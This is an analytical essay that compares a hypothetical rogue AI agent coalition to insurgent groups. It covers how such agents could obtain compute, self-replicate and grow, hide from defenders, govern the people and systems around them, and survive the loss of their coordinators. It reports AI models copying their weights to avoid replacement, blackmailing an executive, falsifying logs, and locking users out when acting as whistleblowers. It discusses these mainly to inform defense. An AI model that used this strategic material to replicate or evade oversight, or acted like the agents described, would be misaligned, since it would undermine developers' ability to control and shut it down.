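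A large data centre, like an oil field, depends on technicians, spare parts and a power company. An AI coalition that seized one would need many people to keep doing their jobs, and any of them could switch it off.

The cheapest option is to use the developer's own computers, as the July agents did. The developer pays for everything, but it can stop every instance at once and will expect some useful work in return.

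Agents could instead rent computers elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described this possibility in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). An agent that paid its own bills, or used someone's account without their noticing, would be beyond its developer's control. But the cloud company could still turn it off, and would do so as soon as the payments stopped.

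The remaining option is to hijack other people's machines. The owners then pay for the electricity and do the repairs without knowing that an AI is using their machines. They can also cut off its access by accident when they restart a device or throw it away.

Congo's armed groups found coltan easy to tax because it was bulky, but they struggled to tax gold, which was easier to hide. Large-scale computing is also hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity, generates bills and sits in buildings that cloud companies watch. Digital money is easier to hide, so companies and governments looking for an AI coalition would probably do better to look for its computers than for its money.

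### When the number of copies grows

An instance that pays its own way can save up and start another. Instances also disappear, because companies close accounts, owners clean their machines and hardware breaks. Whether the population grows depends on which happens faster. Per instance,

daily growth = (income − running cost) / setup cost − daily loss rate

Suppose each instance earns $60 a day and costs $48 a day to run, and setting up a new one costs $100. Each instance's daily profit of $12 then pays for 12 percent of a new instance. If the coalition loses 5 percent of its instances each day, it grows by 7 percent a day, and 100 instances become about 760 in a month. If it loses 15 percent a day, it shrinks by 3 percent a day, and 100 instances become about 40.

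These figures are invented, but they show where such a coalition would be vulnerable. An instance takes a little over eight days to earn $100, so the average instance has to survive at least that long. Income matters just as much, because if it falls by a tenth, to $54, growth at the lower loss rate drops from 7 percent to 1 percent. Defenders could cause that fall without finding any instances, by making the coalition's sources of income less profitable. The coalition might even cause it itself, since thousands of copies looking for the same kind of work would lower the price of that work.

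The formula also assumes steady losses. A coalition that rents everything from one company might lose nothing for weeks and then lose all its instances in an afternoon. If the chance of this is 5 percent a day, the average daily loss is still 5 percent, but the coalition's chance of surviving a month is only 21 percent. Renting from several companies reduces this danger but requires opening more accounts and paying more bills.

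### What the hardware costs

A running cost of $48 a day is $2 an hour, which in 2025 was near the low end of what cloud companies charged for one H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Many charged $3 or $4. At $4 an hour the chip costs $96 a day, so an instance that earns $60 a day loses $36. Larger models need several chips. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model with 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) needed two H100s, while one with 27 billion ran on a single A100, an older and cheaper chip.

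If the coalition buys its hardware, each instance is cheap to run but takes a long time to earn the price of another chip. An H100 cost about $25,000 in 2025. If power and space cost $5 a day, an instance earning $60 a day would have $55 left, or 0.22 percent of that price. Even if the coalition spent all of this on chips and lost no instances, it would take about ten months to double in size. It would shrink if it lost more than one instance in 450 each day.

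Running on a hijacked machine costs an AI almost nothing, and setting up there mostly takes the effort of breaking in, so money matters much less. If each copy tries to take over one more machine a day and 6 percent of attempts succeed, the network grows as long as defenders remove less than 6 percent of it each day.

### How far AI systems can copy themselves

METR published the first detailed estimate, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024. METR considered agents more capable than those of the time and found no decisive barrier to replication on a large scale. It estimated that agents that captured 5 percent of the proceeds from one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $48 a day each, $200 million would pay for about 11,000 instances for a year. METR also judged that the authorities would have trouble finding computers that agents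 had spread over many small, hidden sites.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers getting resources, copying weights, setting up on new hardware and staying in place. Models at that time could do only parts of this. Given ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 kinds of task. But a model that fails 93 percent of single attempts still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and outside a test, a failed attempt might alert somebody. Models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running.

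A year later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Most open-weight models could break in, but few finished the job. These are the results for runs in which the model did not refuse:

| Model | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
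|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The largest of these models often failed when the agent that had broken in started a second agent to do the copying. It also refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs. Closed models could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them copy the large Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4 managed this in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent.

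The copies could then make further copies. In one demonstration, an agent on a machine in Canada received a single instruction. Without further help, it and its successors spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But in the main series of tests, the large Qwen model produced a working copy in only 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If these rates are independent, a chain with one try at each step would complete all three about one time in a thousand.

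Each server had one simple weakness, no defences and a powerful chip that the researchers had paid for. Most machines on the internet have no such chip, and owners usually monitor the ones that do. The experiment therefore shows that the steps can work in sequence, but not how quickly a real network would grow.

It also measured ability, not inclination, since the agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues cite two studies relevant to inclination. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a computer cluster. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them.

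Developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's rules first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards and later as only a checkpoint, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. The developers may have had good reasons for these changes, but they made them while success rates in tests like Palisade's were rising fast.

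### Whether agents can earn a living

In 2025, METR thought that autonomous replication would require an agent to handle tasks that take a person weeks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. Within a year, much smaller models were copying themselves in the Palisade tests. This is consistent with METR's view, because copying a model onto an undefended server is a much shorter task than earning money, paying bills and avoiding notice for months.

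There is much less evidence about this longer task. In an early test in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and answered customers, but it gave discounts to people who asked for them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ended with less money than it started with, even though nobody charged it for computing. Models have improved greatly since then. Criminals already make money with agents. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, mentions hackers who used them to extort companies. But in such cases people choose the victims, collect the money and pay for the computers, so these cases are better evidence about human factions than about a coalition of agents living on its own earnings.

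### The warnings about hijacked networks

A coalition that cannot earn enough could try to run entirely on stolen computing. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the July swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

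Security specialists quickly objected. Numa Dhamani of the company iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, while an AI swarm needs models and compute. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can cut it off, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to supply the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Others thought that AI agents could be dangerous without a complete takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that agents could do damage around the world by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

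John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that very few computers in the world could run the most capable models. Moving such a model would also be easy to notice. At two bytes per parameter, even a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, which would take about six hours to upload from a home connection at 20 megabits per second. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected copying on this scale to show up clearly on a monitored company network.

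A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's researchers addressed the problem of size. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied small models on cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

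The researchers had removed some of the security measures, which made the tests easier, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported this criticism alongside the concerns of Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, about a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could improvise ways into new devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction.

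Martin's charge fits the September warning better than the October paper. Nothing in the experiments suggests that agents could take over the entire internet. Anthropic also stands to gain commercially from fears about small models that anyone can run, because it sells closed models that it can monitor. But Zhou and Freeman made the more modest prediction that such a network would grow slowly, with a doubling time of days, and be hard to shut down because it has no centre.

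A network that doubles every three days grows by about 26 percent a day, so owners and internet companies would have to clean up more than a quarter of the devices every day to shrink it. They would have more time to respond than they did to the Slammer worm of 2003, which at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. But few people check whether their TV box is infected. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, an ordinary botnet of more than 10 million such devices, some of them infected before they left the factory. A network run by AI could therefore plausibly lose few of its devices, even if Anthropic's simplified tests overstate how easily a model could spread.

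Such a network might last a long time and achieve very little, like Metz's loose insurgent networks. Small models are far less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and a TV box runs them slowly. Anthropic suggested that the network might then look for a way into data centres, which have much more powerful chips. But companies there bill for those chips by the hour and have good reason to check who is using them.

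## Hiding among a population and governing it

A company that checks who is using its chips could expose an AI coalition, much as a villager can expose a rebel. Governments usually have far more soldiers and weapons than the rebels they fight, but they have to find the rebels first. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, calls this the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small patrols and raids in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. In 1965 Peru spent more than $10 million to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas.

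As in Uganda, the rebels' neighbours often know who the rebels are, and the rebels can't easily tell which neighbours will inform on them. Members of the group may betray it too. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action.

### Who informs, and where

Kalyvas argues that people's preferences are a poor guide to which side they protect, because in a civil war people do what is safe. He quotes an account of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The local Vietcong could boast that 90 percent of the villagers supported them, and the village chief could report that more than 95 percent had voted.

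Most useful information comes from denunciation, in which ordinary people volunteer a name. Some do it out of conviction and others to settle a private quarrel. The main danger is that the victim's family will denounce the informer to the other side. In a simple version of the argument, a villager informs when

benefit of informing > chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation

Suppose a civilian gains 5 from informing the government and would lose 100 if the rebels retaliated. Where the government is mostly in control, the chance of retaliation might be 4 percent, so his expected loss is 4 and he informs. Where the two sides are equally strong, the chance might be 30 percent, so his expected loss is 30 and he keeps quiet. Where the government has complete control, he could inform safely, but there are hardly any rebels left to report.

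Kalyvas therefore predicts that selective violence, which punishes individuals for what they have done, will be most common where one side is dominant but not fully in control. Evenly contested areas should see little of it. A side that lacks information may instead punish whole villages or ethnic groups, which tends to drive people to the other side for protection. After German troops killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in reprisals in December 1943, their commanders received orders to look for the actual perpetrators first.

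The evidence mostly supports the prediction, with some important exceptions. Kalyvas (2012) reviews the tests in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*. The Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled or those that were evenly contested. But in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, right-wing paramilitaries picked out individuals even in neighbourhoods that the rebels nearly controlled, because they got their information mainly from rebel defectors. Israel also picked out individuals in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues attribute to Israel's much greater power. A government with a large enough advantage can apparently get information without much help from residents.

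False accusations are common too, and nobody can check them all. Kalyvas argues that a side can make some mistakes and still deter people from helping its enemy, as long as they believe it generally knows whom to punish. To maintain that belief, it needs local agents, few blatant errors and enough secrecy that people can't tell who has informed.

### Buying information with services

If governments depend on information, they may be able to pay for it with clinics and clean water. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, model a contest between rebels, a government and a community that decides whether to inform. The community informs when

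value of government services + harm from rebel violence > preference for rebel rule

Suppose the community's preference for rebel rule is worth 8, government services are worth 3 and rebel violence does harm worth 4. Services and harm add up to 7, which is less than 8, so the community stays silent. If the government raises the value of its services to 5, the total is 9 and the community informs. More rebel violence also gives the community more reason to inform, which limits how much violence the rebels can use.

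Information alone does not defeat rebels. In the model,

chance of government control = effectiveness of its forces × information shared

The chance of control is zero if there are no troops or if people give them no information. Services and troops therefore make each other more useful, because services encourage people to give tips and troops can act on them.

In this model, the community has a reason to help the government because it gets the services only if the government ends up in control. American practice in Afghanistan was similar. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who could approve such projects there, 61 percent said they would halt one if local people became more supportive of the insurgents. Berman and colleagues add that a government might prefer a public well to cash because a payment to one person may reveal who informed. They assume that informing is anonymous,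 so their model leaves out the fear of retaliation that Kalyvas emphasizes.

Berman and colleagues tested the model in Iraq, using records of attacks in its 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. The United States had spent at least $29 billion on reconstruction there by the end of 2007. They focused on about $2.9 billion in small projects, most of which military commanders chose to meet local needs. Districts with more spending generally had more violence, but commanders had good reason to spend most where violence was worst, so it is more useful to compare changes in spending with changes in violence.

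On that comparison, spending on small projects reduced violence. In *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, Blattman quotes an earlier draft's finding that each dollar of spending per resident predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people. In a district of 100,000 people, that would be about $53,000 for each incident avoided.

The effect was larger for smaller projects and for spending from 2007 on, when the United States sent more troops. Berman and colleagues found little sign that other kinds of reconstruction spending reduced violence. The timing fits the model, in which services and troops reinforce each other, but much else changed in Iraq in 2007. In Anbar province, local leaders had already started sharing information with American and Iraqi forces in 2006, and violence there fell steadily from that summer. The result also did not clearly carry over to Afghanistan,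 where *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* judges reconstruction to have been ineffective.

### When rebels govern

Rebels can offer services too. In *When Insurgents Rule*, Mampilly writes that the independence movement in Guinea-Bissau held elections in areas it had taken from Portugal, UNITA in Angola ran clinics and schools with a common curriculum, and the Afghan Taliban set up courts. He studied rebel areas in Congo, Sri Lanka and Sudan by asking residents where they took disputes with neighbours and where they went to see a doctor, and then visiting those places. In *Rebel Rulers*, he argues that governing well can make civilians much more willing to comply, and that groups that fail to provide basic services face local unrest.

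Governing also creates expectations. In 2011 the Libyan rebels became responsible for more than a million people in and around Benghazi, who were used to fairly good public services under Qaddafi. Mampilly thinks the rebels might have lost these people's support if the area had collapsed into chaos. He also suggests that rebel leaders may have let attacks on black Africans continue because stopping them would have been unpopular.

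Rebels do not always govern the places they control. Arjona's *Rebelocracy* reconstructs the wartime history of 74 communities in Colombia. Two of the villages, which she calls Librea and Zama, were less than two kilometres apart, and the FARC guerrillas controlled both for about twelve years. In Librea, the guerrillas decided divorces, inheritances and land disputes, and what the shops could sell. In Zama, the peasants' own leaders continued to settle disputes, and the community held the guerrillas off whenever they tried to take over.

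Arjona's explanation begins with the group's time horizon, meaning how much it cares about the future compared with the present. Like Olson's stationary bandit, a group accepts rules that restrain it only if it expects to stay. Its time horizon shortens when a rival army competes for the same area or when its own fighters ignore their commanders. The result is disorder, in which civilians cannot predict what armed men will do to them.

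A group that plans for the long term wants to run everything in a community, an arrangement Arjona calls rebelocracy. It accepts a smaller role, which Arjona calls aliocracy, or rule by others, if the community already has effective and respected institutions, especially for settling disputes, because such a community can resist together. Zama's leaders had this kind of effective, respected authority.

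Some rebels hold territory despite governing it badly. The M23 movement captured the Congolese city of Goma in January 2025 and promised a break with a corrupt state. A year later, according to Afrique XXI's *DRC*, it was struggling to win support, and residents complained of heavy taxes and unaccountable rulers. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* reported that people in another district had to build camps and carry firewood and water for the rebels. The M23's close ties to Rwanda deepened the mistrust, but Rwandan backing also let it hold the city without much goodwill.

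An insurgent group can also govern with less effort by letting others provide services. *Rebel governance or governance in rebel territory?* (2022) found that the rebels who held the town of Ndélé in the Central African Republic rarely provided services themselves. They allowed others to do so as long as it did not interfere with what the rebels could extract.

### The population around an AI coalition

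An AI coalition would depend on computers, accounts and networks that people run, and would work alongside agents that had not joined it. Any of these could be the equivalent of the villagers whom insurgents hide among and govern.

| Who | What they might notice | What the coalition could offer | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI agents | Messages, shared files, odd commands | Help with their tasks | Deleting their work or locking them out |
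| Users | Actions they did not ask for, missing work | Good work, companionship | Revealing their secrets |
| Cloud companies | Heavy use, false identities, unpaid bills | Prompt payment | Damage to their systems |
| Banks | Unusual transfers, suspicious accounts | Fees | Fraud |
| Network operators | Large uploads, traffic between hijacked devices | Very little | Disruption |

Users are the easiest to serve, because an agent that does its normal job well already gives them a reason not to look closely. As in Ndélé, somebody else pays for the service. Some users might actively support the agent, like the people who campaigned in 2025 to bring back GPT-4o. Users are also the easiest to threaten. In an Anthropic experiment that year, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. But a blackmailed user knows that something is wrong, and in the Iraq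 model, harm from rebels gives people a reason to inform on them.

Companies are much harder to intimidate than villagers. A bank employee who receives a threat can pass it to colleagues and the police, and does not have to keep living near the coalition. In many countries banks must report suspicious transfers and may not warn the customer, so the law provides the secrecy that Kalyvas thinks informers need.

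On the other hand, each company sees only a small part of what a coalition does. A villager may know a rebel's name and where he sleeps, but a cloud company might see only a customer who uses many chips and pays on time, and the bank might see only ordinary payments to a cloud company. The coalition could look harmless to both unless they compared records.

For AI systems, the nearest thing to territory is administrator access to machines, and the nearest thing to force is using that access to lock others out, stop their programs or delete their files. On its own well-monitored computers, a developer is like a government in full control and can look for misconduct directly. On a hijacked TV box, there may be nobody nearby to notice anything. Informers would matter most on systems where a coalition has gained some access but other people and agents still work, such as OpenAI's research cluster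 in July. Even there, OpenAI had records of what the agents had done, an advantage more like Israel's than a weak African state's.

Time horizons would also matter. An agent that expects to stop when its test ends has little reason to look after a shared service, and the July agents' traffic knocked one out. A coalition that needed the same service for months would have reason to keep it running and its owner content. By Arjona's reasoning, though, it would stop being careful once the developer began fighting it for control of the machines.

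### Chassang's farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026) asks whether the AI agents around rogue ones could keep them in check. He imagines a future in which AI agents make most economic decisions and humans control only the principles the agents start with. These principles can change, and those of successful agents spread.

In his game, each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops, and needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more are more likely to win new farms, and the new farms inherit their principles. Generosity to humans therefore tends to die out, even though no agent sets out to harm anyone.

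The agents can resist this by refusing to trade. Chassang compared four sets of starting principles. Under all four, agents should send at least half their beer to humans, though the pragmatic set makes exceptions. Altruists trade with anyone. Enforcers trade only with partners that commit to sending humans at least 40 percent. Strict enforcers also require partners to be equally selective about whom they trade with. Pragmatic enforcers apply all these restrictions only while average sharing is above 40 percent. Below that, they trade with any partner that sends humans something, and they share less of their own beer when a partner makes no commitment to humans.

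OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and Chassang ran each version ten times. In every round, 40 farms were replaced. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance of having one of its principles rewritten from scratch, and it then revised the whole list based on recent results.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Trades completed |
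|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Strict enforcers | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Strict enforcement raised the share that humans received but hardly changed the amount, because the agents turned down so many trades that they made less beer. Sharing declined over time in all four versions. In the first three, it averaged about 6 percent over the last 20 rounds. The agents usually weakened their commitment to humans, added conditions to it, or crowded it out with notes about seeds and growth, rather than dropping it all at once.

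Strict enforcers do well only while they are a large majority, because they refuse to trade with selfish farms. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer, selfish farms give away none, and each group trades only within itself. With 80 enforcers and 20 selfish farms, an enforcer finds a willing partner about 80 percent of the time and keeps half its beer, so it can invest 0.40 of a full harvest on average. A selfish farm finds a partner only 20 percent of the time and invests 0.20, so the enforcers grow faster. With 60 enforcers and 40 selfish farms, an enforcer invests 0.30 and a selfish farm 0.40, so the selfish farms grow faster.

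The balance tips when a third of the farms are selfish. To recover from an entirely selfish population, enforcers would have to get past two-thirds, so random changes lead to collapse far more easily than to recovery. If changes of principle are rare and equally likely in both directions, Chassang's formula for the long-run share of enforcers is

(1 − s)^(N − 1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N − 1))

where s is the share of beer that enforcers give away and N is the number of farms. With s at one half and only ten farms, this is about 0.2 percent. Pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap by giving up expensive principles while they are outnumbered. In the mathematical version they then share nothing at all, so humans benefit only if the pragmatists regain a large majority.

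The ranking was the same when Chassang used the small open model Qwen3-8B, and pragmatic enforcers sent humans 34 percent of the beer. But in all these experiments, agents could see their partners' principles, in full or in summary, before trading. A rogue agent would not publish its intentions, and an agent with good principles may not follow them. Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge each other by observed behaviour, which would be harder. Refusing trade also works only if the rogue agents need partners outside their own group, and in July they got most of what they wanted from each other.

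### Agents as informants

Chassang also compares rogue agents to insurgents. No central monitor can watch every interaction in a large population of agents, so he proposes training the surrounding agents to recognize misconduct, keep evidence of it and report it clearly to humans or other agents. This proposal is more speculative than the rest of his paper. The experiments do not test it, because the farming agents can shun each other but have no human authority to report to.

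The July incident is discouraging, since none of about 1,200 agents alerted a human. If each had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of doing so, the chance that none would was only 5 percent. The true rate was therefore probably lower than 1 in 400, although copies of one model are not really independent.

The same arithmetic gives some reason for hope, because one informer can be enough. If training raised each agent's chance of reporting to just 1 percent, the chance that all 1,200 would stay silent would be about six in a million, again assuming that each agent decides independently. Some of the July agents that considered reporting saw no way to reach a person, which a developer could provide. But an agent that refuses to take part may still not report the others, as happened in July.

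Agents in other settings have been more willing to speak up. Some of Google DeepMind's mathematical agents filed complaints about fake proofs, and in Anthropic's experiment with rival copies, many truces included a request for a human to step in. Warning other agents early can also help, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

Current models can also be too eager to report wrongdoing. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when told to act boldly and shown evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed the press and police. Later that year the company tested how several models reacted to misconduct in fictional organizations, and some tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. These tests involved misconduct by people, and an agent may be more forgiving of a copy of itself,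 because it is likely to find the copy's reasoning convincing.

Even a low rate of false alarms could produce far more false reports than true ones. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and 100 of them are misbehaving. If other agents report half of those 100 and wrongly report 1 percent of the rest, the company receives 50 true reports and 999 false ones.

A developer can handle false accusations better than the officials who ran the Phoenix Program in Vietnam could. It can check a report against the accused agent's stored record, and pausing an innocent agent for an hour does little harm. But the records are not completely reliable, since some of the July agents put false entries in theirs. A coalition could also accuse honest agents, as villagers do when they use an army to settle a quarrel, and make so many false reports that the few true ones are hard to find.

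## Losing leaders, splitting and starting again

Once they know who the rebels are, many governments pursue the leader first, with widely varying results. The Shining Path declined sharply after Peruvian police caught its leader, Guzmán, in 1992, but Israel has killed many Hamas leaders and Hamas has replaced them.

### Ties among leaders and ties to villages

Paul Staniland, in *Networks of Rebellion* (2014), traces such differences to leaders' relationships before the war. Founders of a rebel group have little time to build trust, so they depend on the trust they already have. Horizontal ties connect leaders who have worked together for years, perhaps as clerics or student radicals, and vertical ties connect them to the communities where they will recruit and hide. Some networks are unsuitable because, as Masullo (2015) explains in *Book Review*, a bowling league, unlike a dissident student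 group, has no political quarrel with the state.

| Type | Ties among leaders | Ties to communities | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Strong | Strong | Afghan Taliban |
| Vanguard | Strong | Weak | Al-Qaida in Iraq in its early years |
| Parochial | Weak | Strong | Pakistani Taliban |
| Fragmented | Weak | Weak | Italy's Red Brigades in the 1970s |

*Every Insurgency Is Different* (Staniland 2015), a newspaper article, describes what each type of insurgent group can withstand. The Afghan Taliban had local feuds but no internal war, and they survived a decade of American counterinsurgency. Al-Qaida in Iraq moved fast because its leaders were united, but many of its Sunni allies turned on it in 2007. In the Pakistani Taliban, factions fought one another and switched sides, so killing the top leader might affect only his own faction. Examples of fragmented groups are the hardest to find.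 Shyam Hari P. (2016), in a review also called *Networks of Rebellion*, suggests that this is because so few survive.

In Kashmir, several groups fought India with money and training from Pakistan. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front was a vanguard group of middle-class intellectuals with few ties to the countryside. Hizbul Mujahideen was an integrated group that grew out of an Islamist political movement with local roots. India defeated both, but according to one reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16* (McAllister, Christia and colleagues 2015), the loss of leaders did more damage to the Liberation Front, while Hizbul Mujahideen lost once India had cut the group's ties to local communities.

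A group can change type during a war. A vanguard becomes integrated if it builds local ties soon enough. An integrated group can fragment if the government both removes its leaders and takes control of its villages. A foreign sponsor can push a fragmented group toward integration by making its factions cooperate. A parochial group can fall apart if its leaders start killing each other. Staniland admits that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka don't fit his account of change. According to Masullo, their leaders' decisions produced an integrated organization without the local ties the theory requires.

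Fotini Christia, another reviewer, doubts that a government could identify a group's type before the war is over. Staniland replies that he has classified groups while they were still fighting. In 2015, for example, he called Islamic State a vanguard and thought it was most vulnerable to a revolt by its local allies. It later lost its territory mainly to outside armies and militias with foreign air support, so he may have identified the type correctly without predicting how the group would be beaten.

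### Three studies of killing or capturing leaders

Staniland's cases suggest that removing a leader should work against some groups but not others. Three statistical studies of the average effect reached conflicting results.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which a group lost a leader. Jordan counted a case as a success if the group ended within two years of the loss, and 17 percent of cases met that standard. Groups that lost leaders were also less likely to decline than groups that kept them, so she concluded that removing leaders was ineffective and might backfire.

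Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. Each had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or appeared on a major power's terrorism list. Their top leaders were killed or captured 204 times. Price used a survival model, the kind medical researchers use to compare death rates among patients, and accounted for the group's size, ideology and allies and the wealth of the state it fought. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect would last.

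Governments choose when to go after a leader, often when they are already winning or losing, so the timing could explain the results of both of the other studies. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) instead compares successful attempts with failed ones, on the theory that luck often decides which succeed. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Johnston found 118 attempts in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. A success raised the chance that the campaign ended that year by about 27 percentage points, and the chance of a government victory by about 32.

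### Why they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers define failure. If a group has a 5 percent chance of ending in any given year, and losing its leader makes it 3.6 times as likely to end, its yearly chance rises to 18 percent. It then has about a one in three chance of ending within two years. The two in three such groups that last longer would count as failures of the policy under Jordan's test, but Price's model would still show a large effect. Jordan (2012) points out in *Article Review 15* that about 30 percent of Price's actual groups ended within two years of losing a leader. She asks whether his method credits the policy with the collapse of groups that ended much later for other reasons.

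The studies also covered different cases. Price studied terrorist groups, while Johnston studied guerrilla wars, including some against groups that did not target civilians. Both counted only the loss of the top leader, which probably does the most damage. Jordan also objects that Johnston's failed attempts are a poor substitute for groups that nobody attacked, since a failed attempt may have effects of its own, especially if it kills bystanders.

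The effect of losing a leader also depends on the group's age. In Price's model, a group that loses its leader in its first year is almost nine times as likely to end. The effect is about half as large after ten years and may have vanished by twenty. Jordan also found that groups more than twenty years old withstand such losses well. Johnston found a larger effect in older campaigns, but he divided campaigns at ten years, which puts an eleven-year-old rebellion in the same category as a forty-year-old one.

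None of the three could measure a group's structure well. Price relied mostly on whether a group had one leader or several, which he admits is a weak measure. Jordan argues that a group with fixed roles and written procedures depends less on any one person. Al-Qaida in Iraq, which kept expense reports and payrolls, is a good example. American forces killed its founder in 2006, and an American and Iraqi operation killed two of his successors in 2010, yet by 2014 the group had become Islamic State and held a third of Iraq. Its paperwork may have helped it survive the loss of its leaders, though it also exposed the group to its enemies.

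Johnston's comparison gives the most convincing evidence of cause and effect, though it includes only 46 successes. Together with Price's finding on age, it suggests that removing a leader is well worth trying against a young group that depends on that leader, but is much less likely to be decisive against an old group with established procedures.

### Victory can split a group too

Rebel groups also break up from within. Michael Woldemariam's *Insurgent Fragmentation in the Horn of Africa* (2018) links these splits to changes in territory. Both losing and gaining territory tend to divide a group, and groups hold together best in a stalemate. He argues that fighters cooperate because they need each other to survive. They doubt that the organization can protect them after a defeat, and they need it less after a victory.

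A split does not always end a rebellion. The Eritrean Liberation Front lost ground to Ethiopian offensives in the late 1960s and soon broke into factions. Some of these formed the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which drove the older group out of the country and won the war in 1991.

A coalition like the one in July would be especially likely to lose members if it succeeded, since agents that joined because they were stuck would then have no reason to stay. Members with conflicting assignments could also turn on each other once there was something worth dividing, as Anthropic's three copies did over a single program. A stalemate might hold agents together, since an impossible task gives them a reason to keep asking for help, but nobody has tested this.

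### Removing the leader of a group of copies

According to Price, losing a leader can destroy a group only if the leader matters to its success and is hard to replace. A group that loses a human commander also loses the friendships, reputation and judgement he built over years. When an AI coordinator stops running, another instance of the same model has the same skills and can read whatever the first one wrote down. The July coalition found a new coordinator within about a day of losing its most important ones.

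If shared training can take the place of years of working together, an AI coalition would start out most like one of Staniland's vanguards. Its members would understand each other well but have shallow ties to the people and companies they depended on. Vanguards suffer most from losing their leaders, but an AI coalition would be less vulnerable because copies are easier to replace than people who have worked together for years.

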